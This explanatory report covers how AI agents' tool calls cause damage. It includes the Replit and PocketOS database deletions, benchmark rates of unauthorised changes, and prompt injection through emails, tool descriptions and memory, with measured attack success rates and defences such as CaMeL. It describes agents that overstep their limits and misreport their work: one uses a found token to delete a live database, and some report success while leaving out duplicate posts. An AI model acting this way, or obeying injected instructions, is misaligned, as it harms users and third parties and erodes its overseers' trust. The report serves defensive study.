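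The GPT results aren't strictly comparable with the others. The GPT models wrote free answers to a sample of 300 questions, whereas for the open models Ross and colleagues checked which of four prepared responses each model assigned the highest probability. Only 18 of the 300 questions came without tools, so the GPT figures in the last column are rough.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what models can do in 2026. Zeng and colleagues give newer results for a simpler test, in which none of the available tools is relevant to the question. Leading models correctly made no call 80.2 percent of the time on average, and open models 62.5 percent. Any response without a call passes, even a wrong answer, so the test doesn't show whether newer models have become better at asking for details or admitting that they can't help.

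### Calls that never happen

A model can also write about a call without making one. When Sun and colleagues told the models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but almost never produced a valid call. Llama 3.1 8B made 2 calls on 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent. Llama 3.3 70B made none, and its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent.

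If a model writes "I'll look that up" and stops without calling a tool, the user can see that the answer is missing. But if it writes "I checked the library's website, and it closes at four" without having searched, the user gets a guess that looks like a verified answer. A call to a tool that doesn't exist is easier to catch, because the harness can reject it and record the error.

None of the five studies reports how often models falsely claim to have used a tool. Counting valid calls would not distinguish such a claim from an honest answer from memory, since neither contains a call.

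## What can go wrong when a call changes something outside the model?

A mistaken call that changes something outside the model can delete a company's records or pay the wrong supplier, whereas a needless calculator call only wastes a little time. This damage can happen even when the request is harmless, there is no attacker, and the model is working only on the assigned task.

### Sorting calls by their effects

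How bad a mistake turns out to be depends on whether someone can undo it, how far it spreads, whose property it touches and whether anyone sees it in time. Here are some examples:

| Call | Can someone undo it? | How far does it spread? | Whose property? | Who might see it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft email | yes | no further than the account | the user's | the user, before sending it |
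| Move a shared meeting | yes, but guests may already have changed their plans | everyone invited | the group's | the guests, if they get a notice |
| Pay a supplier twice | usually, if the supplier agrees | the payer and the supplier | the payer's | whoever checks the accounts |
| Email one customer's details to another | no | anyone who receives the message | the first customer's | often nobody |
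| Delete the only copy of a database | no | everyone who relies on it | the company's and its customers' | often nobody, until something stops working |

What can go wrong depends on the particular call as well as the tool. The same deletion tool can remove a temporary file or the only copy of the payroll records.

Labels attached to a whole tool can therefore give only a rough warning. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a test of tool calling, refers to four such labels in the Model Context Protocol. "readOnlyHint" marks a tool that changes nothing, and "destructiveHint" marks one that may delete or overwrite things. "idempotentHint" means repeating a call has no further effect, and "openWorldHint" means the tool reaches outside systems. None of them covers whose property a call affects or whether anyone will notice. The labels are also only claims by whoever wrote the server.

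### Where reading and acting blur

A call meant only to read can still do harm. In the earlier example of a secret takeover, a search for the competitor's name could reveal the plan, and nobody can take the query back from the search company.

Opening a web page can also change something. By convention, a request that fetches a page shouldn't change anything, but the website's programmers decide what it does. Suppose a model opens a link in an email to find out what the email is about, and the link confirms a paid one-year subscription. The address may not have indicated that opening the link would do this.

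Saving a note is an acting call that can cause harm long after it is made. Its immediate effect is small, because it only adds a line to a file, and anyone can delete that line. But suppose a model misreads a conversation and saves the note "refunds under €200 don't need approval". It may then issue refunds without approval for months, and people may never look at the file. Even if someone finds the note and deletes it, that won't recover the money already refunded.

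So a call's worst plausible effect is a better guide to whether it needs extra care than the label "reading" or "acting". After a failure, the call's intended purpose is still useful for working out what went wrong.

### From a mistake to damage

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of permitted changes, and a program compared the model's calls with that list. In 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, the model made at least one change that wasn't on the list. The rate depended heavily on the kind of trap in the task.

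| Trap | Example request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
| Extra work that looks helpful | reply to a customer about an outage | also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Similar-looking target | reply to the latest request for a packet | replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
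| Knock-on effects | move a review to 11 am | sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

A wrong target or argument is the simplest way for a call to cause harm. The call can fit the schema and still be wrong, as with the multiplication of 374 by 28, and the harness can't determine which email the user meant.

Guessing was much more common, even though every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. Models acted without asking in 76.1 percent of ambiguous tasks where the target belonged to a thread, a series or a similar structure, compared with 10.6 percent where it stood alone. Some of these tasks may not have needed a question, since human reviewers agreed that one was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

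A model can also guess how the user wants a task done. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one file to another without appending the same content again on a second run. The agent meets this condition by emptying the source file. The merged file is correct, but the user never asked to change the source.

Stale or false information can make a sensible plan destructive. Suppose a command to create a folder called "archive" fails, but the model carries on as if it had worked and moves five files to "archive" one at a time. On Linux or a Mac, the first move renames the file to "archive", and each later move overwrites the previous file, so only the last one is left.

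A model can have accurate information and still cause harm if it doesn't connect the facts. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that they can detect only by combining two harmless-looking facts. For example, one page might list a meal's ingredients and another the guest's allergies.

Retries cause a different problem. If a payment service takes too long to reply, the harness may report a timeout, which doesn't show whether the payment went through. Trying again could then pay the bill twice, but giving up could leave it unpaid.

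Checking whether a call succeeded before retrying it helps, but isn't always enough. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) introduced faults of this kind on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, then published again. The first attempt had only been delayed, so the announcement appeared twice. In another run, the model had attached an idempotency key to its request, an identifier that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeat, so the retry did no harm. This works only with services that support such keys.

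In the LinkedIn run, Opus 5.5 reported that the task was complete, and GPT-5.4 mini did the same after sending an email twice. A report of success makes any other mistake harder to repair, because the user has no reason to look for damage. The report can mislead the user without containing a false statement. The announcement was on LinkedIn, as Opus 5.5 reported, but the report left out the second copy.

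### Measured failure rates

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of how often agents do something dangerous. Its test system, ToolEmu, used one language model to make up tool replies instead of running real tools, and another to judge the agent's actions. In 144 test cases, the second model judged that even the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time, though human reviewers considered only about 69 percent of the flagged failures realistic. The agents used 2023 models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

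More recent tests often run the calls and use a program to check the effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Models that completed more tasks did not tend to make fewer such changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88 percent of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent.

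The paper also reports that 12.8 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The ambiguous tasks raise this figure, because they had no goal to meet and every run of them counted as successful. On the 156 clear tasks, it was 4.1 percent. The test measures whether a change was authorised, not how serious it was, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, someone outside the organisation could see at least one of those changes.

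Chen and colleagues report much higher rates, but they built their test from tasks in which an agent had already done harm. A language model made small changes to each of 200 ordinary programming tasks, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, until an agent completed the task and also did some specific harm. This produced 1,046 cases, and the test uses the 150 that two judge models rated highest.

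They then gave these tasks to four stronger models that they had not used to build the test. On average, the models completed 95.1 percent of the tasks, but only 37.0 percent without causing the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of completion without the harm, at 44.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 26.7 percent.

These figures show that stronger models still make mistakes that were discovered with weaker ones, and that checking only whether the task was completed would miss them. They don't mean that agents do harm in most programming work. Human reviewers rejected 4 of the 25 cases they examined, so some of the recorded harms may not be real. But each case checks for only one harm, so any others go uncounted.

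### How small error rates add up

An agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, so even a low error rate matters. Suppose that 0.5 percent of acting calls do damage, independently of one another. The chance that a run of *n* calls does some damage is

P = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each call independently has a 0.5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error passes 50 percent at 139 calls and reaches about 63 percent at 200. To keep that chance below 5 percent over 200 calls, the error rate would have to be under about 0.026 percent, or one call in 3,900.

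Errors are not independent when they have the same cause. A model that reads 04/05 as 4 May when the user means 5 April will probably make that mistake with every appointment on the list. In the extreme case, 0.5 percent of runs go wrong on all 200 calls and the rest make no errors. The average error rate per call is still 0.5 percent, but only one run in 200 does any damage. If half of all runs have an error rate of 1 percent per call and the other half make no errors, about 43 percent of runs do some damage.

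For a given average error rate, this kind of clustering makes a damaging run less likely but more destructive. The office tests suggest that errors cluster, since ambiguous requests produced unauthorised changes several times as often as clear ones. The 63 percent figure is therefore probably too high for a realistic mix of tasks with that average error rate, and too low for a long run of ambiguous tasks.

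Abdelwahab observes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it. Errors that follow the first damage increase the total damage, but they don't change the chance that a run does some damage.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze meant to prevent any change to the live system. Later sections cover agents that go against instructions and the outside limits that can stop them.

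The agent could change the live data because nothing separated that data from the work in progress. Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit and kept its database there, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also offered Lemkin a refund, SFist (2025) reports.

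The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

Most of what is known about what happened comes from Lemkin's posts. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model can produce a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it is true.

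The best documented case of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab gave an account for Railway, which hosted the database. The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

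Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything else. Abdelwahab confirms that it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says every token had full powers. Abdelwahab disputes this, listing tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. In both accounts, the agent had far more authority than its task required.

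The backups were in the same volume as the database, so they disappeared with it. If an original and its backup each had a 1 percent chance of loss, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in 10,000 if they were stored separately. In the same volume, one deletion removes both, so the chance stays at 1 in 100.

More than 30 hours later, Crane had restored a three-month-old copy but still didn't know whether Railway could recover the lost data. Railway eventually recovered the database, but by then people had already arrived to collect cars on the first Saturday, when the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

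People make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same command. The customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent, whereas deletions through the company's website could be reversed for 48 hours. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. A model may pick the wrong target more or less often than a person does, but the lack of a delay made both mistakes much more serious.

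A third report about Railway is less certain. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo says that he asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk. Nothing in the post confirms his account, and Abdelwahab says that this agent holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

### Tools in combination

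In *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) considered tools that look things up, make calculations or read sensors fairly safe, and tools that send messages to other people or operate physical objects much riskier. They argued that combining the two kinds "amplifies the risks of each". In their example, a model uses simple tools to find a person's phone number, record the person's voice in a call, imitate it to get a bank password reset and empty the account.

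The PocketOS deletion fits the argument well, though it involved no criminal plan or elaborate series of steps. The agent needed its ability to read files to find the token, and its ability to send web requests to use it. Someone who reviewed each ability separately might have approved both.

The office tests give weaker support. Models made unauthorised changes in 21.0 percent of runs when related records were spread across different tools, compared with 9.4 percent when the target stood alone. But the rate was about as high, at 22.1 percent, when the target belonged to something like an email thread or a series of meetings. These results suggest that links between records lead to errors. The tests didn't compare a small set of tools with a large one, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from adding tools.

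Some combinations of tools reduce risk. A calculator makes a wrong payment less likely, and a tool that lists recent transactions lets a model check before it pays again. Schneier and Sanders' warning is most convincing for combinations in which one tool supplies the means to misuse another, as when a file reader can reach passwords.

### What people gain by delegating

People accept these risks because agents usually complete the tasks they are given. Fortune notes that users can now get software built by describing what they want, without learning to program. Abdelwahab says that many of Railway's customers now reach the service through an agent. Even after losing his database, Lemkin told Fortune that such tools, though not yet ready, would become fit for many commercial uses.

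On the clear tasks in the office tests, the models reached the goal in about 86 percent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 8.4 percent. If nothing else counts, the harm from delegation roughly equals the benefit when the average unauthorised change does about 10 times as much harm as a finished task does good. Most unnecessary comments on a ticket do far less harm than that. But if one unauthorised change in a thousand did enough harm to cancel the benefit of 10,000 finished tasks, that alone would bring the average to 10. A user could see hundreds of good results before such a loss occurred.

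The gains and losses may also fall on different people. PocketOS chose to use an agent, but the rental businesses and their customers had no say in that choice and probably didn't know about it.

In a smaller experiment in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but the share of tasks that met their goal also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. That drop is easier to justify when the policy prevents the loss of a database than when it prevents stray comments on tickets.

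## How can text returned by a tool take control of the model?

The agents that deleted databases did so without an attacker, but someone can cause the same kind of damage on purpose by putting instructions in text that a tool will return, such as an email or a web page. If the model obeys, it uses its principal's authority to do what the attacker wants. A prompt injection is text that the model obeys as an instruction even though the text's source has no right to instruct it.

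### Instructions and data in one sequence

A tool result can work as an instruction because it reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Markers divide these parts, but the model treats a tool result as data rather than instructions only as far as it has been trained to. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide whether to follow it.

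Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so the visitor can write text that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has no separate input for text that it should read but not follow as instructions.

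Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

A model can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because some are legitimate. If a booking tool replies that the departure date must be in the future, the model should correct the date. If a user asks for help installing a program, the model may have to follow the steps on a web page. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on what its principal wants, and it can't tell that from the wording of the result alone.

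### An email with instructions in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant has a tool that reads the inbox and a tool that sends messages. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's other emails to an outside address.

The model calls the reading tool, and the harness inserts all the emails into the context, including the stranger's. If the model follows the instructions in the passage, it writes a call to the sending tool with the outside address. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. The call passes both checks because the user might have made the same request, and the harness runs it with the user's credentials. The model then writes the summary, and the user may never find out about the forwarded emails.

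Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, stress this last point. Users mostly read only the final answer, and the record of tool calls is often too long to check. In one of their test scenarios, a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the account, but the user misses the deadline.

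### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. The operators had given this one permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there.

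The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. Without a capability for the billing file, the user couldn't have directed the compiler to it.

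The email assistant is the same kind of deputy, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. But the compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could tell what the user had supplied. When a model writes an address into a call, the call doesn't record whether the address came from the user or from a stranger's email. To apply Hardy's remedy, a designer also has to track where each value came from.

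*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks for ordinary programs. It relates this property to information-flow integrity, which limits how untrusted input can influence protected data.

### What it takes to steal data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

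- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

An attacker can steal data only if the model has access to private data, reads untrusted text through which the attacker can reach it, and has a way to send the data out. A model with no way to send data out may still obey the attacker, but the data stays where it is. These three conditions make Schneier and Sanders' general warning about combining tools more specific, because someone can check for them before connecting any tools.

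The third condition covers more than email, because a model can also put private data into a search query, the address of a web page or image it requests, or a link that the user then clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave.

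People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and the Model Context Protocol makes combining tools easy. One GitHub server met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's programming tool Antigravity. Hidden text in an online guide got the model to collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out through a browser.

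Removing one condition prevents theft but may not prevent other damage. The assistant that hid the contract deadline did not need a way to send data out. A programming agent with no private data could still follow malicious instructions in a file and add a security hole to the program it is writing. Keeping out all untrusted text would also prevent these attacks, but an email assistant can hardly do that when anyone can write to the inbox.

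### Three ways in

Hostile text can reach the model through tool results, tool descriptions or stored memories. Tool results are the most obvious route, since strangers can write the emails, web pages, shared documents and code comments that tools return.

Tool descriptions come from whoever runs the server, and the harness usually puts them into the input before the user's question. A hostile description can therefore influence the model even if the model never calls that tool. For example, a weather tool's description could contain instructions for handling the user's files, and the model might follow them using a file tool from a different server. Reviewing the description at installation helps only if the server doesn't change it later.

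Stored memories can let an attack affect a model after the hostile text is gone. Suppose text on a web page causes a model to save a note that invoices from a certain supplier don't need checking. A week later, in a new conversation, the harness loads the note and the user asks the model to pay some bills. The note looks like something the model learned from its principal. An attacker could also plant a note like the one about refunds in the earlier section, which came from a misreading.

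Memory also makes Willison's conditions harder to check. One session might read untrusted pages without access to private data, and another might handle private data without reading any pages. Each looks safe alone, but if they share a memory, hostile text can pass from the first to the second. A filter that inspects only tool results could also miss hostile text in a tool description or a note loaded from memory.

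### Measured success rates

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced an early standard test for these attacks, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each trial pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and a program decides from the tool calls and the final state of the accounts whether the attack succeeded. The first results showed that the test was difficult for both attackers and defenders. However, *AgentDojo* describes its attacks and defences as relatively simple, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

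People invent better attacks when they are free to experiment. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2 percent) worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model's final answer also hid it.

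Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call it had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more than 0.5 percent of the time.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, which raises their chance of success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports success rates by number of attempts for 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If the attempts were independent, the rates within 15 attempts would be about 3 percent for Opus 5 and 38 percent for Sol. The actual rates are lower probably because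 some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and further attempts on a hard one add little.

Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested the rival models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The competition's organisers had also given each company the successful attacks on its own models, so newer models may do better on attacks of this style than on unfamiliar ones.

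Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their attacks. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, first without extra safeguards and then with them. All the models could reason before they answered.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts each | Computer use, 200 attempts each | Browser, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40, then 15 | 7 of 14, then 8 | 81 of 129, then 1 |
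| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40, then 5 | 4 of 14, then 4 | 9 of 129, then 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40, then 11 | 4 of 14, then 3 | 71 of 129, then 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40, then 4 | 1 of 14, then 1 | 11 of 129, then 0 |

In the coding test, only 0.56 percent of the attempts against unprotected Opus 5 worked, but at least one succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Those figures may be too low, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5. On the other hand, it knew the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each one, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every try.

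Results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. Nearly all attacks on Mythos 5 failed in the coding test, but 29.7 percent succeeded in the browser test without safeguards. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All 200 attempts failed in one coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

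The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zeros in the browser column, though the article also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios, and new kinds of attack might succeed more often. The result also depends on safeguards that check both what the model reads and what it does.

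Still, the models have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers broke through Opus 4.5 in 33.6 percent of cases within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 has largely caught up with Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, though it did worse than those larger models on a separate benchmark, mainly when operating graphical interfaces.

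Even a low success rate can produce many victims if an attacker writes to many people. At 0.2 percent, one email to each of 10,000 users' assistants would succeed about 20 times, and nobody would see repeated attempts. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language models, despite few recorded incidents. The number recorded may be low because attackers seldom try it or because victims seldom notice it.

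### Training the model to rank its sources

One defence is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions typically come first, then the user's, and instructions in text from tools carry no authority. The next section covers the rankings that companies have published.

To teach a ranking, a developer can take an ordinary task, insert a hostile instruction into a tool result, and train the model to answer as if the instruction weren't there. The training also needs cases where the model should use guidance from a tool, such as the booking tool's error message. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore all such guidance.

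Training a model to resist instructions in tool results can reduce the number of tasks it completes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tool result in 1,000 contains an attack. Training makes the model resist 99 percent of these attacks, all of which it would otherwise have obeyed, but also makes it ignore useful guidance in 1 percent of harmless results. In 100,000 results, the training prevents 99 attacks and causes the model to mishandle 999 harmless results. If each mishandled result spoils a task, the training is worthwhile only if an average attack does at least ten times as much harm as a spoiled task. That is likely for an assistant that can make payments, but not for one that only looks up recipes.

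Training makes a model less likely to obey an attack, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. All 13 models in the public competition were vulnerable, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Attackers who adapt to a published defence have often defeated it, even when its developers had reported that no attack succeeded.

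### Fixing the plan first

Another defence is to assume that some model will obey hostile text and to limit what that model can do. Willison proposed using two language models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and builds on it.

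Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from a supplier called Northgate and email the total to the accounts department. The planning model receives this request but not the invoice, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
invoice = find_latest_email(sender="Northgate")
total = extract(invoice, "the invoice total")
send_email(to="accounts", body=total)
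```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this plan line by line. It calls the email tool and stores the invoice with one tag for its sources and another for its permitted readers. It then passes the invoice to a second model, which extracts the total but can't call tools. The interpreter also stores the total with tags, and the planning model never reads it.

Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward other emails, the second model may follow it but can only return a wrong value, because the plan has no step that forwards emails and nothing in the invoice can add one.

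An attacker can still exploit a fixed plan when untrusted text supplies part of a call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a confidential contract to whatever address Northgate gives in its latest email. If an attacker alters that email to give another address, the assistant will follow the plan and send the contract there. The tags let the policy deny this call, because the address came from an outside email and its owner isn't one of the contract's permitted readers.

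When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, the usual rule for such tags is:

sources = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When two values are combined, the result keeps the sources of both, but only people who may read both values may read it. If Ana and Ben may read a salary list, and Ben and Carla may read some meeting notes, only Ben may read a text that combines them. This comes close to Hardy's remedy, because the permission to use a value now stays attached to it.

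### What CaMeL can't protect

CaMeL doesn't stop false information in untrusted text from reaching people. If the invoice gives a false total, a permitted call will send it to the accounts department. A web page can also mislead a user who asks for a summary of it.

CaMeL trusts only the planning model, so the design also relies on that model receiving only trusted text. But a user might paste a hostile email into the request. A poisoned tool description would also reach the planner, because the planner has to know which tools exist, and so would a poisoned memory if the harness loads it with the request.

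Someone also has to write the policies. In the invoice example, a policy might let only an email's sender and recipients read its contents. This would stop the assistant from sending the total to the accounts department, so the company would have to add an exception for colleagues. Each exception allows a few more actions that an attacker could exploit. If a policy instead asks users to approve every doubtful call, they may approve calls without reading them.

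*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as its error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, a plan might stop with an error only when a private file contains a certain word. Anyone who could tell that it had stopped would then know the file contains that word, even if no call sent the file's contents. *CaMeLoT* proposes using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

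The drop in completed tasks comes mainly from requests whose steps depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. The table compares how the two defences would handle four requests, based on their designs.

| Request | Model trained to rank sources | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Email the invoice total to the accounts department | usually works; a hostile invoice might still take control | works if the policy permits it; a hostile invoice can only falsify the total |
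| Send the contract to the address in the supplier's email | may send it to an attacker's address | the policy can block it, but may also block a genuine new address |
| Follow the setup steps on this web page | can work, if the model separates the steps from an attack | can't plan the steps before reading them |
| Find out why this program fails and repair it | works as usual, with some risk from poisoned files | hard to plan, because each result determines the next step |

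A developer could use CaMeL for payments and routine office work, where the steps are known in advance, and rely on a trained model for research and programming. But open-ended programming agents read the most unfamiliar text, and they are often allowed to run any command on a user's computer.

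## What are models told about the limits of their authority, and do they keep to them?

An agent that can run any command on a computer can do far more than most of its tasks require. Developers therefore train models on written rules about how to use their authority, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In 2026, models from both companies went well beyond their assigned tasks in tests where the testers had turned off some safeguards.

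### Whose instructions count

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command, with its own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool results have no authority of their own, so a model should treat any instructions they contain as information. OpenAI, a developer or a user can change this for a particular source. If a user asks a model to follow the setup steps on a web page, the steps have the user's authority and no more.

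Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should trust an operator roughly as an employee trusts a manager, within limits Anthropic sets. Instructions in documents, search results and tool results count only as information. The same goes for messages from other AI agents, unless an agent has the role of operator or user. If another agent passes on an approval it couldn't have given itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check it before doing anything harmful or irreversible.

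### Scope, side effects and stopping

The two sets of rules agree on most points about delegated work, though they put them differently.

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What is the scope? | the sub-goals, side effects and stopping points agreed with the principal; the model may not widen it alone | what the principals have asked for and authorised |
| Which side effects are acceptable? | those that the chain of command authorises, openly or by implication | none that are high-stakes and that the principals would prohibit if asked; harm to outsiders also counts |
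| What about irreversible steps? | prefer reversible ones, and limit the damage a misunderstanding could do | take special care before anything destructive |
| When should the model stop and ask? | when the scope needs to change, or a wrong guess could be serious | above all, just before a destructive step; otherwise look for ways to keep working |

OpenAI treats some permissions as implied. For example, a programming agent may change the files it is working on without asking, but an assistant may not make even a small donation to charity on the user's behalf. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

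OpenAI's rules work like a contract. The model works out what its principals have authorised and does only that. Anthropic prefers to develop a model's judgement and keeps strict rules for a few cases, but it gives specific advice about obstacles such as a failed test or a refused permission. It tells Claude to be wary of reasoning its way to a conclusion that lets it finish the task, especially the conclusion that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude is allowed to report that it can't do the task as specified.

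### A password in an old settings file

Suppose a company asks an agent to put last month's sales figures into a report, but the agent's login doesn't give it access to the sales database. While searching a shared folder for another copy of the figures, the agent finds a colleague's password in an old settings file. The password would open the database, which the agent only needs to read.

Under OpenAI's rules, searching the folder is within scope because the company gave the agent access to it for this job, but logging in as the colleague is out of scope because no principal has granted that access. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude has to consider whether the company would forbid the login if asked, which it probably would. Claude should also report the refused login instead of trying to get round it. Under both sets of rules, the agent should leave the password alone, explain why the figures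 are missing, and mention that there is a password in a shared folder.

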